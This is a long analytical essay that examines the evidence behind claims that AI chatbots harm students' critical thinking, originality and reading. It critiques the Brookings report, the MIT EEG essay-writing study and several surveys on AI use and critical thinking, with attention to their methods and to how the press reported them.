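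Only 7% of students mentioned emotional harm from chatbots, far fewer than the teachers who did. According to Piedmont Exedra, the Brookings report cautions that students may not be emotionally dependent, or may lack "the self-reflective capacity" to recognise it. That is a fair point, but it also applies to the 65%, which can't by itself show that students see what is happening to them. fitzyhistory takes that figure as proof that students know exactly what they are doing. They probably do know that they are taking shortcuts, but they are in a much worse position to know what they have lost by taking them, and they may be repeating what adults have told them about AI.

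The interviews also can't show how common anything is, because they included hardly more than one student per country. Brookings doesn't explain on its task force page how the researchers picked the participants. The selection matters because people with strong views about AI are more likely to agree to an interview about it, and students who belong to an organised network may be unlike their classmates. The researchers then chose which remarks to print, and newspapers were more likely to repeat "Students can't reason" than a teacher's remark that most of the class seemed much as before.

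Penuel's criticism that the authors don't systematically weigh evidence by quality or type is therefore important here. The National Education Policy Center adds that this leaves readers "to draw divergent conclusions", and they have. fitzyhistory concludes that the harms "are already here". GBH describes "a surfeit of evidence" that students who use AI are already seeing declines in knowledge, critical thinking and even creativity. ProFuturo concludes that the report's method was meant to map possible trajectories, not to measure immediate impact.

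ProFuturo is right about the interviews. A teacher's impression of decline is a reason to run a test, but the authors could have labelled it as an impression, so that readers knew the most frightening sentences in the coverage were mostly impressions. The authors openly say that rigorous long-term studies are scarce, but readers can easily forget a general warning by the time they reach a quotation about students who can't think.

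### Testimony from outside the study

People outside the Brookings study have reported similar things. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, gathered views on AI from 81,000 people. The Sendfull newsletter's *ep. 89. Cognitive Offloading to AI* (2026) reports that educators were 2.5 to 3 times more likely than the average participant to say they had witnessed "cognitive atrophy" first-hand. This is useful support because Anthropic's study is far larger than Brookings', and a company that sells a chatbot has no obvious reason to exaggerate the damage chatbots do.

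The newsletter gives the ratio without the percentages, so it is hard to tell how large the problem is. If 2% of all participants reported atrophy, then 5% or 6% of educators did. If 15% of all participants did, then between 38% and 45% of educators did. The newsletter also mentions "well-founded methodological critiques" of the study.

Anthropic's definition of atrophy also makes a high figure for educators likely. It covers skill loss, declining critical thinking, intellectual passivity and "students bypassing learning". A teacher who has caught one student copying an essay from a chatbot has witnessed atrophy by this definition, even if that student writes as well as ever. Accountants and nurses have fewer chances to see this, which explains part of the gap between educators and everyone else. "Educators" can also include people who teach adults.

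Surveys of students are better at measuring how many use AI than what they think it does to them. Fortune (2026) cites a Pew Research Center report from early that year, based on nearly 1,500 parents and teenagers, in which 57% of teenage students used AI to search for information and 54% used it for schoolwork. The 54% includes both students who have a chatbot test them on vocabulary and students who have it write their essays. The Gallup survey in which more of Generation Z had grown angry about AI comes closer to measuring opinion of the technology, but people can be angry about AI because of jobs or art without worrying about their own minds. Neither survey can confirm or refute the Brookings figure of 65%.

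The high school English teacher who wrote *AI undermines education* took AI away from tenth-grade students. Some of them said that their ninth-grade teacher had generated assignments with AI and that students had used AI to complete them. Weaning some of them off it was "quite painful", with several failed assignments and referrals for academic dishonesty. These students clearly depended on AI, but the story comes from one classroom, has no comparison group, and doesn't separate students who couldn't do the work from those who had got used to not doing it. It is still more informative than most of the quotations in the report, because the teacher saw what the students could do without AI.

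## The MIT study of brain activity during essay writing

Researchers at the MIT Media Lab had university students write three essays with ChatGPT and a fourth without it, and recorded their brain activity as they wrote. *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, June 2025) reports the results and introduces the term "cognitive debt" for the harm the researchers suspected. In her May 2026 commentary for Brookings, Winthrop cites a study of brain activity during writing as evidence that AI can harm children's thinking. She almost certainly means this paper, because she quotes its wording.

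### Design

Kosmyna and colleagues recruited 60 adults from five universities around Boston, including MIT, Harvard and Wellesley, and reported results for 54. The average age was 22.9. The reported range is 18 to 39, but no one in the group could have been 39 because the standard deviation was only 1.69 years, so 39 was probably the upper age limit for taking part.

The researchers randomly assigned 18 people to each of three groups. The ChatGPT group could use only ChatGPT, the search group could use Google and any website but no AI, and the unaided group could use nothing. In each session, everyone had 20 minutes to write an essay on a question from the SAT, the American university entrance test, such as "Should we always think before we speak?" The researchers interviewed them afterwards. Two English teachers and an AI program marked the essays. The teachers didn't know there were groups.

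The sessions took place over four months, and participants received $100 for attending three. Eighteen people came to an optional fourth session, which paid another $50. Nine from the ChatGPT group now wrote unaided, and nine from the unaided group used ChatGPT. Nobody had told them about the swap. Each chose a topic they had written about in an earlier session.

### What an EEG records

An electroencephalogram, or EEG, records tiny changes in voltage on the scalp, which arise when large numbers of brain cells are active together. The MIT team used a headset with 32 electrodes. The voltage rises and falls in rhythms, which researchers sort by speed into bands: delta (below 4 cycles a second), theta (4 to 8), alpha (8 to 12) and beta (12 to 30). For example, they associate theta with holding things in working memory and alpha with attention to one's own thoughts, but these associations are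 loose.

"Connectivity" here means a statistical relationship between two signals. Suppose a certain pattern at the back of the head regularly precedes a related pattern at the front by a fraction of a second. The signal at the back then helps to predict the signal at the front, and the researchers treat this as a connection from back to front. They calculated the strength of such connections in both directions for every pair of electrodes, which gives a grid of 32 × 32 = 1,024 values for each band. A weak connection means that one signal is little help in predicting the other, not that nerve fibres are damaged or missing.

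It also doesn't mean that someone is thinking badly. Kosmyna told Scientific American, in *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?*, that more connectivity isn't necessarily good or bad. It can be a sign that people are deeply engaged in a task, doing it inefficiently, or overwhelmed by it.

### The first three essays

The unaided group had stronger connectivity than the ChatGPT group overall. In the alpha band, 79 connections were significantly stronger in the unaided group and 42 were significantly stronger in the ChatGPT group. The figures were 65 and 29 for theta, and 78 and 31 for delta. SiliconANGLE (2025) and other outlets reported that connectivity was "up to 55%" lower with ChatGPT, which is the top of the range. In the slower part of the beta band, total connectivity was 7% lower.

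Kosmyna and colleagues conclude that connectivity fell steadily as people got more outside help, from no tools to Google to ChatGPT. Their direct comparison of the search and ChatGPT groups doesn't show this. Total alpha connectivity was almost the same (0.901 for search and 0.891 for ChatGPT), and total theta connectivity was higher in the ChatGPT group (0.920 against 0.826). Across the connections where the search and unaided groups differed, the search group had only about half as much theta connectivity. So the clearest difference was between writing with a tool and writing without one.

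The most widely reported result, from the interviews, was that ChatGPT users couldn't quote from essays they had just handed in. The table shows the number of people in each group of 18.

| | ChatGPT | Search | Unaided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave no correct quotation, session 1 | 18 | 3 | 2 |
| Gave no correct quotation, session 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Gave no correct quotation, session 3 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Felt the essay was fully their own, session 1 | 9 | 6 | 16 |
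| Felt the essay was fully their own, session 3 | 12 | 17 | 18 |
| Satisfied with the essay, session 1 | 17 | 18 | 15 |

The gap in the first session is too large to dismiss because of the sample size. But it had mostly closed by the second session, when participants knew the question was coming. If ChatGPT had no effect on quoting, chance would still produce a gap as large as the one in the third session about a quarter of the time. People who wrote with ChatGPT could evidently remember a sentence when they had a reason to. Students don't usually expect to be asked to quote their homework, so the first session may be the better guide to school. It also fits teachers' reports that students can't recall their own assignments.

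In the most detailed published critique, *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) object that reciting one sentence is a poor test of learning and that understanding the argument matters more. The MIT researchers did ask participants to summarise their main points, but Stanković and colleagues found no results from that question in the paper. They also point out that a low sense of ownership may be accurate, as when someone says an essay is half theirs because ChatGPT wrote the other half.

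The search group had much weaker brain connectivity than the unaided group in several frequency bands, yet its members quoted their essays about as well and were the most satisfied with them. This is evidence against treating low connectivity as a warning sign.

### What happened when ChatGPT was taken away

Only the fourth session of the MIT study, in which nine ChatGPT users wrote unaided, bears on lasting harm. The first three sessions compared the brain activity of people writing with ChatGPT to that of people writing without it. Lower activity in the ChatGPT group shows that writing with ChatGPT takes less mental effort, but not whether it weakens a person's ability to think without it. Testing for that requires having both groups write unaided.

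Those nine had stronger connectivity in every band than the unaided group had in its first session. TechSpot reported that their brain activity had "reset to a novice level", but Kosmyna and colleagues write that it did not. Their connectivity was below that of the unaided group's second and third sessions in the alpha band, below that of the third in the beta band, and roughly equal to that of the third in the delta band. Kosmyna and colleagues suggest that the former ChatGPT users were concentrating but did less of their own planning and reasoning, perhaps because they were used to having help.

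Whether this is bad news depends on which of the unaided group's sessions it is compared with. These nine people had stronger connectivity during their first unaided essay in the study than the unaided group had during its first, but they already knew the headset, the time limit and the topic, which could account for the difference. Their alpha and beta connectivity was weaker than the unaided group's in its third session, but by then that group had practised writing without help. A fairer test would have had some of the unaided group write a fourth essay unaided, on a familiar topic, at the same time. Stanković and colleagues recommend a control group of this kind.

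The study couldn't have detected a decline because nobody in the ChatGPT group wrote an unaided essay at the start. The fourth session could show at most that they had missed some practice, though very little, which is closer to what Winthrop calls stunting. Over four months they wrote three 20-minute essays with ChatGPT, an hour in total, while also writing whatever their universities required, with or without AI. If an hour of ChatGPT could measurably weaken a Harvard student's ability to plan an essay, a year of homework done with it should have an obvious effect.

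The quotation test could have helped settle the matter, but Stanković and colleagues noticed that the paper contains two opposite accounts of it. The table shows how many people gave a correct quotation in the fourth session.

| | Results section | Discussion section |
|---|---|---|
| Nine former ChatGPT users, now unaided | 7 | 1 |
| Nine former unaided writers, now using ChatGPT | 1 | 7 |

According to the results section, former ChatGPT users could quote their work perfectly well once they wrote it themselves, which would mean the problem lasted only as long as they used the tool. According to the discussion section, the problem persisted after they stopped using ChatGPT, and the paper's case for lasting effects is based on this account. The results section's account fits better with session 1, in which people's memory of an essay depended on whether they had written it, but only the original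 data can settle which is right.

One other memory result is clearer. All nine former unaided writers recognised all three topics they had written about in earlier sessions, compared with only three of the nine former ChatGPT users. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large, even with so few people. The result suggests that people remember less about an essay they write with ChatGPT, which matters if the essay is meant to teach history, but it doesn't show that they have become worse at thinking.

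The people who switched to ChatGPT after three unaided essays had stronger connectivity than the ChatGPT group had in any session. Their alpha-band total was 0.823, while the ChatGPT group's had fallen from 0.547 in its first session to 0.107 in its third. Kosmyna and colleagues take this as a sign that students should do their own work first and bring in AI later. That may be good advice, but the higher figure could equally reflect the effort of using a new tool. They attribute the ChatGPT group's falling connectivity to efficiency gained through practice, but the former ChatGPT users' low connectivity to under-engagement. Both explanations could be right, but the EEG can't distinguish efficiency from under-engagement, so they are partly reading their expectations into the data.

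### Criticism and follow-up

Stanković and colleagues calculate that the study needed about 159 people to have a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. The more usual standard of 80% is less strict, but by the same formula it would still require about 100 people, nearly twice as many as took part. The fourth session was much less likely to detect such an effect because it had only nine people in each group. Adam Green, a neuroscientist at Georgetown University, told Scientific American that having so few participants adds uncertainty, and that rewriting an old essay may draw on different mental resources from writing a new one.

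The number of comparisons is another problem. With 1,024 values per band and the usual 5% threshold, about 50 differences would look significant even if ChatGPT had no effect on the brain. The authors write that they corrected for this, but Stanković and colleagues couldn't work out how, or for which tests. The alpha band had 121 significant differences, so chance probably doesn't explain all of them. But neighbouring electrodes pick up much of the same activity, so one chance difference can appear many times.

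The paper has other signs of haste. One chart shows people switching from the unaided group to the search group, though nobody did. According to the conclusion, the unaided group reported higher satisfaction than the others, but it was the least satisfied in the first session and never caught up with the search group.

The study is also a poor model of school because its participants weren't much like schoolchildren doing homework. In *The Cognitive Debt of Digging Through Preprints*, thebsdetector notes that they had already done very well on the SAT and were paid about $33 an essay. They had no grade to earn and no reason to learn anything. However, a student who wants a good grade might rely on ChatGPT more than they did.

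Much of the press coverage went further than the authors did. *No, ChatGPT isn’t ‘making us stupid’*, published by Transformer, describes headlines that ChatGPT was "making you dumber". After such headlines, Kosmyna and Hauptmann (2025) asked journalists in *FAQ for "Your Brain on ChatGPT"* not to use words such as "dumb", "brain rot", "harm" and "damage". They were partly responsible for the misunderstanding, since they wrote of "a likely decrease in learning skills" in their own abstract. Kosmyna also told *Time* that "developing brains are at the highest risk", according to *MIT Study Finds ChatGPT Can Harm Critical Thinking Over Time* (2025). That may be true, but she had studied only adults.

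The authors released the paper before peer review because they thought the subject was urgent, and they expected review to take four months to two years. Sinoxiv, a Chinese repository, dates the paper 31 December 2025, which may mean they revised it then and corrected some of these errors. In September 2026, *PAUSE* (2026), a paper about a tool that helps people reflect on their use of AI, still cited the study as a preprint. The follow-up that Kosmyna and Hauptmann announced is about "vibe coding", in which people have AI write software for them, so it won't replicate the essay experiment.

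### Cognitive debt

According to *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026), Ward Cunningham first used the metaphor of "debt" in 1992 to describe programmers who save time by releasing unfinished code that later becomes hard to change. Kosmyna and colleagues apply it to people who save effort by repeatedly letting AI do the work but later become less able to think for themselves.

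Their evidence for this debt is mostly that former ChatGPT users kept returning to a narrow set of ideas when they wrote unaided. They inferred this from interviews and from repeated phrases on three topics, and they call the finding preliminary. It is weaker than that, because anyone answering the essay questions would probably use some of the same phrases, whatever tool they had used for the earlier essay. The phrases include "before speaking", in essays on whether to think before we speak, and "perfect society", in essays on whether a perfect society is possible. The nine essays were also spread over several topics, so there were very few on each.

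Other researchers have since used the term to mean different things. *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026), a study of students' habits with AI, describes a "cognitive debt cycle" very similar to the Brookings feedback loop. Like the Brookings report, the study presents its cycle as a possibility raised by its findings, not as something the researchers observed.

*Cognitive Debt* (2026), a mathematical model, defines the term more exactly. Each person has a stock of cognitive capital, *k*, which is their ability to reason without AI. They also have a stock of debt, *b*, which is the work they produced with AI but couldn't reproduce, check or correct alone. The debt depends on *a*, the share of demanding steps the person hands over to AI, from 0 to 1, and on *x*, the deliberate practice that reduces it. Using AI only as a tutor or checker counts as *a* = 0.

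By this definition, the essay on *Macbeth* that Owen copied from ChatGPT adds to his debt, because he couldn't have written or defended it. A lawyer who has ChatGPT draft a routine contract takes on no debt if she could have written it herself. By the same definition, the MIT team could have used a better test than asking participants for a quotation: taking away their essays and asking them to rebuild their arguments and answer objections.

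### Winthrop's summary of the study

In her commentary for Brookings, Winthrop makes three claims about the study. She is right that people who used ChatGPT showed less neural engagement than those who did not, if "engagement" means connectivity while they were writing.

Her second claim, that the essays they produced were "of lower quality", has some basis in the paper. In the abstract in the full text, Kosmyna and colleagues write that the ChatGPT group did worse on "scoring", but the abstract on the arXiv page has "behavioral" instead. The marks were mixed. The two teachers found many of the AI-assisted essays "soulless" and gave them lower marks for content and uniqueness, but higher marks for language, structure and accuracy. On one topic, whether having too many choices is a problem, both the teachers and the AI program rated the content of the ChatGPT essays high and that of the unaided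 essays low. Stanković and colleagues think the study leaves open whether ChatGPT made the writing better, worse or only different.

A fair summary would have said "less original", not "lower quality". The claim of lower quality also fits poorly with the Brookings argument that students come to depend on AI because it gets them better grades. A larger experiment supports the part about better grades. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) recruited 419 adults and found that those who wrote with help from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 or both produced better essays than those who wrote without it.

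The third claim is the most serious mistake. Winthrop says the essays reflected writers who were less critical, easier to manipulate and less creative, and who had absorbed shallow or biased views. In the paper, these are predictions. The first three are examples of the "long-term costs" that cognitive debt would bring, and the last is something people "risk" when they repeat an AI's suggestions without checking them. Kosmyna and colleagues didn't test whether anyone had become easier to manipulate, and they list effects on creativity among the subjects for future studies.

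## Two surveys of adults on AI use and critical thinking

In the same Brookings commentary, Winthrop cites "one large study" in which people who used AI more had lower critical thinking scores, especially if they were young. Her description fits *AI Tools in Society* (Gerlich, 2025), a survey of 666 people in the United Kingdom.

Rogelberg (2026), in the Fortune article *America's math and reading scores tanked after schools ditched textbooks for screens*, writes that the Brookings report "gave credence" to early research linking AI use to worse judgement and critical thinking skills. The research Rogelberg cites includes a second survey of adults, Microsoft's February 2025 study *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025). Neither survey tested participants' critical thinking.

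### Lower scores among heavy AI users

Michael Gerlich, of SBS Swiss Business School, advertised the survey on social media. Of the participants, 110 were aged 17 to 25, 321 were 26 to 45, and 235 were 46 or older, so any children among them were 17. Almost half of all participants had a doctorate.

They answered 23 questions, most of them on a scale from 1 to 6. Gerlich says the critical thinking questions draw on the Halpern Critical Thinking Assessment, an established test of 50 questions and problems. But the questionnaire at the end of the paper contains no problems to solve. Its eight critical thinking questions ask people to rate themselves, for example on how often they evaluate their sources and how confident they are that they can recognise fake news. The Decoder's *Frequent AI use linked to lower critical thinking scores, research shows* nevertheless said that heavy AI users did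 worse on critical thinking tests, and Winthrop's mention of "scores" gives a similar impression.

Confidence can raise people's self-ratings regardless of their skill. Someone certain that he can spot fake news might give himself a six, while a historian who knows how often experts have been fooled gives herself a four. Half of the eight questions are also about information from AI, such as whether people question the assumptions behind it. People who distrust AI probably score high on these questions and use AI less, which may explain part of the link between AI use and lower scores.

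The other two measures have little to do with chatbots. The main question on AI use gives virtual assistants and recommendation algorithms as examples, so a person could answer it with Alexa or Netflix in mind. The questions on cognitive offloading are about Google, smartphones and other digital devices, and never mention AI.

Gerlich found that people who used AI more rated their own critical thinking lower. The paper reports this as a correlation, a number from −1 to 1 that is negative when one quantity tends to fall as the other rises, and close to zero when the two are unrelated. But it gives two different sets of correlations, one right after the other, and doesn't explain why they differ.

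| | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| AI use and offloading | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| AI use and critical thinking | −0.49 | −0.68 |
| Offloading and critical thinking | −0.48 | −0.75 |

The first −0.49 matches a correlation Gerlich reports between AI use and a single question about evaluating sources. The first set may therefore use answers to single questions, and the second may combine several answers. Both sets point in the same direction, but the strength of the link is unclear.

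In September 2025 the journal published *Correction* (Gerlich, 2025) because the paper had printed the same table as the results for both critical thinking and "deep thinking activities", meaning how often people do things like reading, solving puzzles or debating. The correction replaced the table for deep thinking activities, and according to the correction, the conclusions were unaffected. But the new table has the same figures for education as the table still printed for critical thinking. Those figures roughly fit the spread of answers to the question about deep thinking activities, so the missing results are probably the ones for critical thinking. The paper also cites the critical thinking table as evidence that scores differ with AI use, but the table has no row for AI use.

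### What "mediates" means

Gerlich's other main claim is that cognitive offloading "mediates" the link between AI use and critical thinking, meaning that AI use leads people to offload more, which weakens their critical thinking. To test this, a researcher measures the link, then measures it again among people who offload equally. If the link works through offloading, it should be weaker in the second measurement.

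In this survey, each extra unit of AI use went with a critical thinking score 0.42 lower. Among people with the same level of offloading, the difference was only 0.17. The other 0.25 is the "indirect effect", the part that supposedly runs through offloading:

0.42 = 0.17 + 0.25

Offloading thus accounts for about 60% of the link. If it accounted for all of it, the 0.17 would have been zero.

This calculation can't show that AI use came first, because everyone answered all the questions at the same time. The causes could run the other way. People who dislike working things out may look up answers instead, and this habit may lead them to AI. With the same formula and the second set of published correlations, offloading accounts for 57% of the link in Gerlich's order and 53% in the reverse order. In the first set, the figures are 38% and 83%. The higher share isn't evidence for the reverse order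 either, because with three quantities measured once, the formula will split the link in whatever order the researcher chooses.

Gerlich writes that the correlations suggest a "feedback loop" in which offloading worsens the decline in critical thinking. This closely resembles the cycle in the Brookings report, but the survey collected data at only one point in time, so it cannot show a loop that develops over time. Gerlich acknowledges that the survey relied on self-reports and that its sample may be biased, and recommends experiments and studies that follow people over several years.

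### The same correlation without any harm

Suppose 200 students take a reasoning test. Half of them score 70 and half score 50. AI has no effect on anyone's score, but the weaker students find their schoolwork harder, so 75 of them use AI heavily, compared with 25 of the stronger students.

| | Students who score 70 | Students who score 50 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy AI users | 25 | 75 | 55 |
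| Light AI users | 75 | 25 | 65 |

Heavy users score ten points lower on average, and the correlation between heavy use and test scores is −0.50, almost the same as Gerlich's −0.49. Heavy users could score lower even if AI had helped them. If it had raised each of their scores by three points, they would still be seven points behind.

This is reverse causation, in which the supposed effect is really the cause. A third factor, such as education, can produce the same pattern. In Gerlich's survey, people with more education used AI less and rated their critical thinking higher. Researchers can adjust for education by comparing people with similar qualifications, but they can't adjust for things they didn't ask about, such as boredom at school.

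Some researchers suspect that reverse causation is common here. *Differentiation under pressure*, a study of graduate students, argues that most research treats critical thinking as a consequence of dependence on AI, when it may instead determine how students come to use AI. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, which followed more than 2,000 adults for a year, found signs of reverse causation with loneliness. On a broad measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use social chatbots more. But on a single question about isolation, more chatbot use predicted more loneliness later, so the apparent direction depended partly on how loneliness was measured.

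Testing the 200 students again a year later would help. If AI made no difference and everyone gained five points, the gap would still be ten points, but it would grow if AI held heavy users back. The gap could also grow because weaker students were already learning more slowly before they used AI. Researchers would need at least one more test, from before the students started using AI, to see how fast each group was already improving.

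### Confidence in AI and in oneself

Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft, surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. The researchers asked participants when they thought critically about the AI's output, but didn't compare heavy and light users. Most participants were young adults, with 86 aged 18 to 24, 143 aged 25 to 34, and only 28 aged 45 or older. The researchers recruited them through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies.

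The participants described 936 tasks they had done with AI, such as writing emails or fixing code. For each one, they said whether they had done any critical thinking. For six kinds of mental work, including recalling facts, analysing a problem and evaluating the result, they also compared the effort the work took with the effort it would have taken without AI. They rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the AI could do the task and that they could do it themselves.

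Respondents reported thinking critically in 555 of the 936 tasks, or 59%. Most of their answers said that AI had reduced the effort this took, with the share ranging from 55% for evaluating to 79% for understanding and organising information.

Confidence in the AI made the biggest difference. With each extra point of confidence in the AI, the odds that someone reported critical thinking halved, other things being equal. If a person had a 60% chance of thinking critically about a task, one more point of confidence in the AI would lower it to 43%, and one more point of confidence in their own ability would raise it to 66%. The results for effort were similar but weaker. People with more confidence in the AI reported less effort for five of the six kinds of mental work, and people with more confidence in themselves reported more effort for only two, applying knowledge and evaluating. The largest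 of these differences was about a quarter of a step on a five-step scale.

This is probably partly because people who know a subject can see when the AI is wrong, as a lawyer might notice a missing clause. In their written answers, 58 of the 319 participants said they had trouble checking the AI's work, often because they didn't know the subject.

Others had less worrying reasons. Fifty-five said a task was too trivial to need critical thinking, and 44 said they lacked time. If an AI nearly always tidies up meeting notes correctly, it's sensible to check them less. Lee and colleagues didn't mark the AI's answers, so they can't tell us how often people trusted it when they shouldn't have.

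They write that their analysis "does not establish causation", and that participants sometimes confused putting less effort into a task with thinking less critically about it. As in the MIT study, finding that people make less effort with AI doesn't show that they have become less able without it.

Rogelberg is therefore wrong to include this survey among research that found worse critical thinking skills. According to the headline of an earlier Fortune article, *AI might already be warping our brains* (Berger, 2025), the study warns that AI leaves people's judgement "atrophied and unprepared". Those words come from the paper's introduction, where the authors describe Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 point about automation, that people whose machines handle all the routine cases lose the practice they need for the difficult ones. This may well apply to chatbots, but the survey didn't test it. Burns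 told Rogelberg that she "absolutely" believes critical thinking is declining, and she may have other grounds for this.

### Studies that asked other questions, set tests or followed people

Later surveys found a positive link between AI use and critical thinking, where Gerlich's found a negative one. In *The use of AI tools in academic writing*, college students who used AI more had higher critical thinking scores. The researchers also used a form of mediation analysis, which suggested that AI use goes with better self-regulated learning (planning and monitoring one's own study), which in turn goes with better critical thinking. *The Impact of Generative AI Use on Graduate Students' Research Competence* also reports a positive link, though a small one. These surveys are no better than Gerlich's at showing what causes what, since keen students may simply try more tools.

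The link tends to be negative when researchers ask about dependence on AI instead of use. *Dependence on Generative Artificial Intelligence Among Medical Students* found lower critical thinking among students who depended on AI more, but describes the association as weak to small. A student who has a chatbot criticize her essay plan every evening uses AI a great deal, but she isn't dependent on it in the sense that worries Brookings. Two studies of "AI use" can therefore reach opposite results and both be right, if one sample contains more students like her and the other more students like Owen.

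*Critical Thinking in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that comparatively few studies combine people's everyday AI habits with an objective measure of how well they reason without help. One study that used a test gave 213 Italian students the Critical Reasoning Assessment and questionnaires about their attitudes to AI. Its title, *Student interaction with ChatGPT can promote complex critical thinking skills*, is the opposite of Gerlich's conclusion. A test is much better than a self-rating, but comparing test results with questionnaire answers can't show whether ChatGPT improved students' reasoning or better reasoners got more out of ChatGPT.

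*Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025) reports six studies, with 1,365 people in total, in which more frequent users of AI reported thinking more critically about its answers. In a test, people who rated themselves higher were also better at judging whether AI-generated statements were true, so the self-ratings have some value. But judging AI's answers is a skill that frequent users have more chances to practise, and it could improve while their ability to write an argument got worse.

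Two studies followed students over time. *AI literacy mediates AI assisted diagnosis participation and critical thinking* tracked medical students for a year while they used AI to help diagnose patients under supervision. The researchers proposed that taking part affected the students' understanding of AI, which then affected their critical thinking. The data fitted this order better than the reverse. Students who started with stronger critical thinking understood AI slightly better six months later, but the effect was small. This counts somewhat against reverse causation, at least where a supervisor decides how students use AI. Brookings would call that narrow use, so the study has little bearing on students using a chatbot alone at home.

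The more useful study, *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (Chen, Judicke and colleagues, 2026), followed 153 Carnegie Mellon undergraduates through a mathematics course on writing proofs. The researchers gave students a chatbot and counted their messages rather than relying on self-reports. They then compared the counts with marks in an exam the students took without AI. Students who started with less confidence in their abilities used the chatbot more. But even among students with similar confidence and similar marks in the previous exam, every 100 extra messages was associated with a mark about three points lower in the next exam.

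That adjustment deals with much of the problem of reverse causation, but not all of it. A student who did well in the previous exam and then got lost in the new material would send more messages and also do worse, even if the chatbot did no harm. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that struggling students may seek more help.

The researchers could also compare the chatbot with a second tool in the same software, which commented on a proof only after the student had submitted an attempt. Less confident students used both tools more, but only heavy use of the chatbot went with lower marks. If struggling alone explained the lower marks, heavy use of the second tool would probably have gone with them too. This is some evidence that the harm comes from getting the reasoning before trying to produce it. It isn't conclusive, because students chose which tool to use, and those who only wanted an answer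 had good reason to choose the chatbot. When the researchers randomly chose which students got access to both tools first, early access made no significant difference to marks on the next exam.

### From adults to children

None of these studies was about schoolchildren. The two surveys from early 2025 mostly covered people who had finished school before ChatGPT existed. Gerlich submitted his paper in October 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT came out. A survey of adults who learned to think without chatbots might detect a decline in their thinking, but it can't detect stunted development, which is Winthrop's main concern.

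Gerlich's comparison of age groups doesn't show that AI affects young people more. People aged 17 to 25 used AI more and scored lower on critical thinking than older people, and Winthrop takes this as a sign that the young are particularly at risk. But few people under 25 have a doctorate or long professional experience, so they might rate their critical thinking lower even without AI. To show a greater effect on young people, Gerlich would have to show that the link between AI use and critical thinking is stronger among them, and the paper gives no separate correlation for each age group.

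The survey by Lee and colleagues may apply better to students, because it suggests why they would check AI's work less than professionals do. Adults reported less critical thinking when they trusted the AI and doubted themselves, and a student new to a subject often has good reason to do both. If the pattern holds for fourteen-year-olds, the students with the most to learn from checking would be the least likely to do it. But adults at work also know that a mistake could lose them a client or their job, and 116 of the 319 said fear of bad consequences made them think critically. Homework rarely has such consequences, unless a teacher asks the student to explain it.

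Most research on young people is still about their opinions. The title of a RAND report, *More Students Use AI for Homework, and More Believe It Harms Critical Thinking* (Schwartz and Diliberti, 2026), sums up its findings from a panel of young Americans. Their concern is worth taking seriously, but as evidence it has the same limits as the interviews for the Brookings report.

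## Evidence on originality in writing and on reading

Burns and colleagues also claim that AI makes students' ideas more alike and that AI summaries wear down students' patience with long texts. These claims are narrower than the claim of a decline in critical thinking and should be easier to test.

### Two to eight times as many ideas

According to Fortune, the Brookings report refers to a "homogeneity of ideas" and cites research in which each additional human essay contributed two to eight times as many unique ideas as each additional ChatGPT essay. This is almost certainly *Homogenizing effect of large language models (LLMs) on creative diversity*, by Moon, Green and Kushlev, because Apeejay News' *AI essays less diverse than student writing* gives the same range for it. Moon and colleagues analysed 2,200 college admission essays. Applicants wrote the human ones between 2018 and 2022,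 before ChatGPT came out, and GPT-4 answered the same questions.

The researchers measured "unique ideas" by using software to score how varied the essays were in meaning, not by having someone read the essays and count ideas. *Human-Generated Content Achieves More Divergence than LLM-Generated Content* (Moon, Kronthal and colleagues, 2024) describes what appears to be an early version of the analysis. The software gives each word a position according to its meaning, so that "oven" is close to "bread" and far from "gravity". A text scores higher the further apart its words are. An essay that connects a grandmother's bakery with the physics of heat would score higher than one only about the bakery.

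The researchers then drew thousands of random groups of up to 34 essays and measured how much higher a group scored than a single essay. If the essays are all about the same things, adding another to a group barely changes the group's score.

Moon and colleagues found that the gap in new ideas between human and AI essays widened as they included more essays. If each AI essay added one new idea and each human essay added two to eight, for example, the human lead would grow from 10–70 ideas after ten essays to 50–350 after fifty. Real essays don't each add the same amount, though. In the early analysis, the gain grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of essays, so going from 10 essays to 20 added about as much as going from 5 to 10.

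The gains in this table come from curves fitted in the early analysis, and the published figures may differ.

| | Random applicants | Applicants balanced by ethnicity | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essays | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Average score of one essay | 829.9 | 829.0 | 826.9 |
| Gain from pooling 34 essays | 5.1 | 6.2 | 0.7 |

Pooling human essays thus gained about seven times as much as pooling GPT-4 essays. The difference between individual human and GPT-4 essays was much smaller, and Apeejay News reports that GPT-4's essays sometimes matched or beat the applicants' on measures of creativity. A teacher who read only one GPT-4 essay might therefore see nothing wrong with it.

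The middle column helps to explain the gap. Individual essays from an ethnically balanced group were no more varied, but pooling them added more variety, presumably because the applicants had led more varied lives. GPT-4 has no life experience of its own, so asking it for 200 personal statements is a bit like asking one student for 200. It would be surprising if they were as varied as statements from 200 people. Students who use AI usually give it some details of their own, so their essays probably differ more than GPT-4's did.

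### Other prompts and other models

Moon and colleagues prompted the model to be creative, changed its settings, and had it reason step by step. According to Apeejay News, these changes made individual essays more original, but as a group the model's essays still added less variety than the human ones.

All the AI essays came from GPT-4, which is now several generations old, so the study doesn't show whether a different model would do better. Other research suggests that switching models wouldn't help much. KQED's *The AI 'Hivemind'* describes a study in which more than 70 language models gave similar answers to brainstorming and creative writing prompts. *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment in which Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett gave the same creativity tests to 22 chatbots and 102 people. Each chatbot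 did about as well as the average person, but the chatbots' answers were much more alike. When the researchers turned up the randomness, the chatbots produced nonsense.

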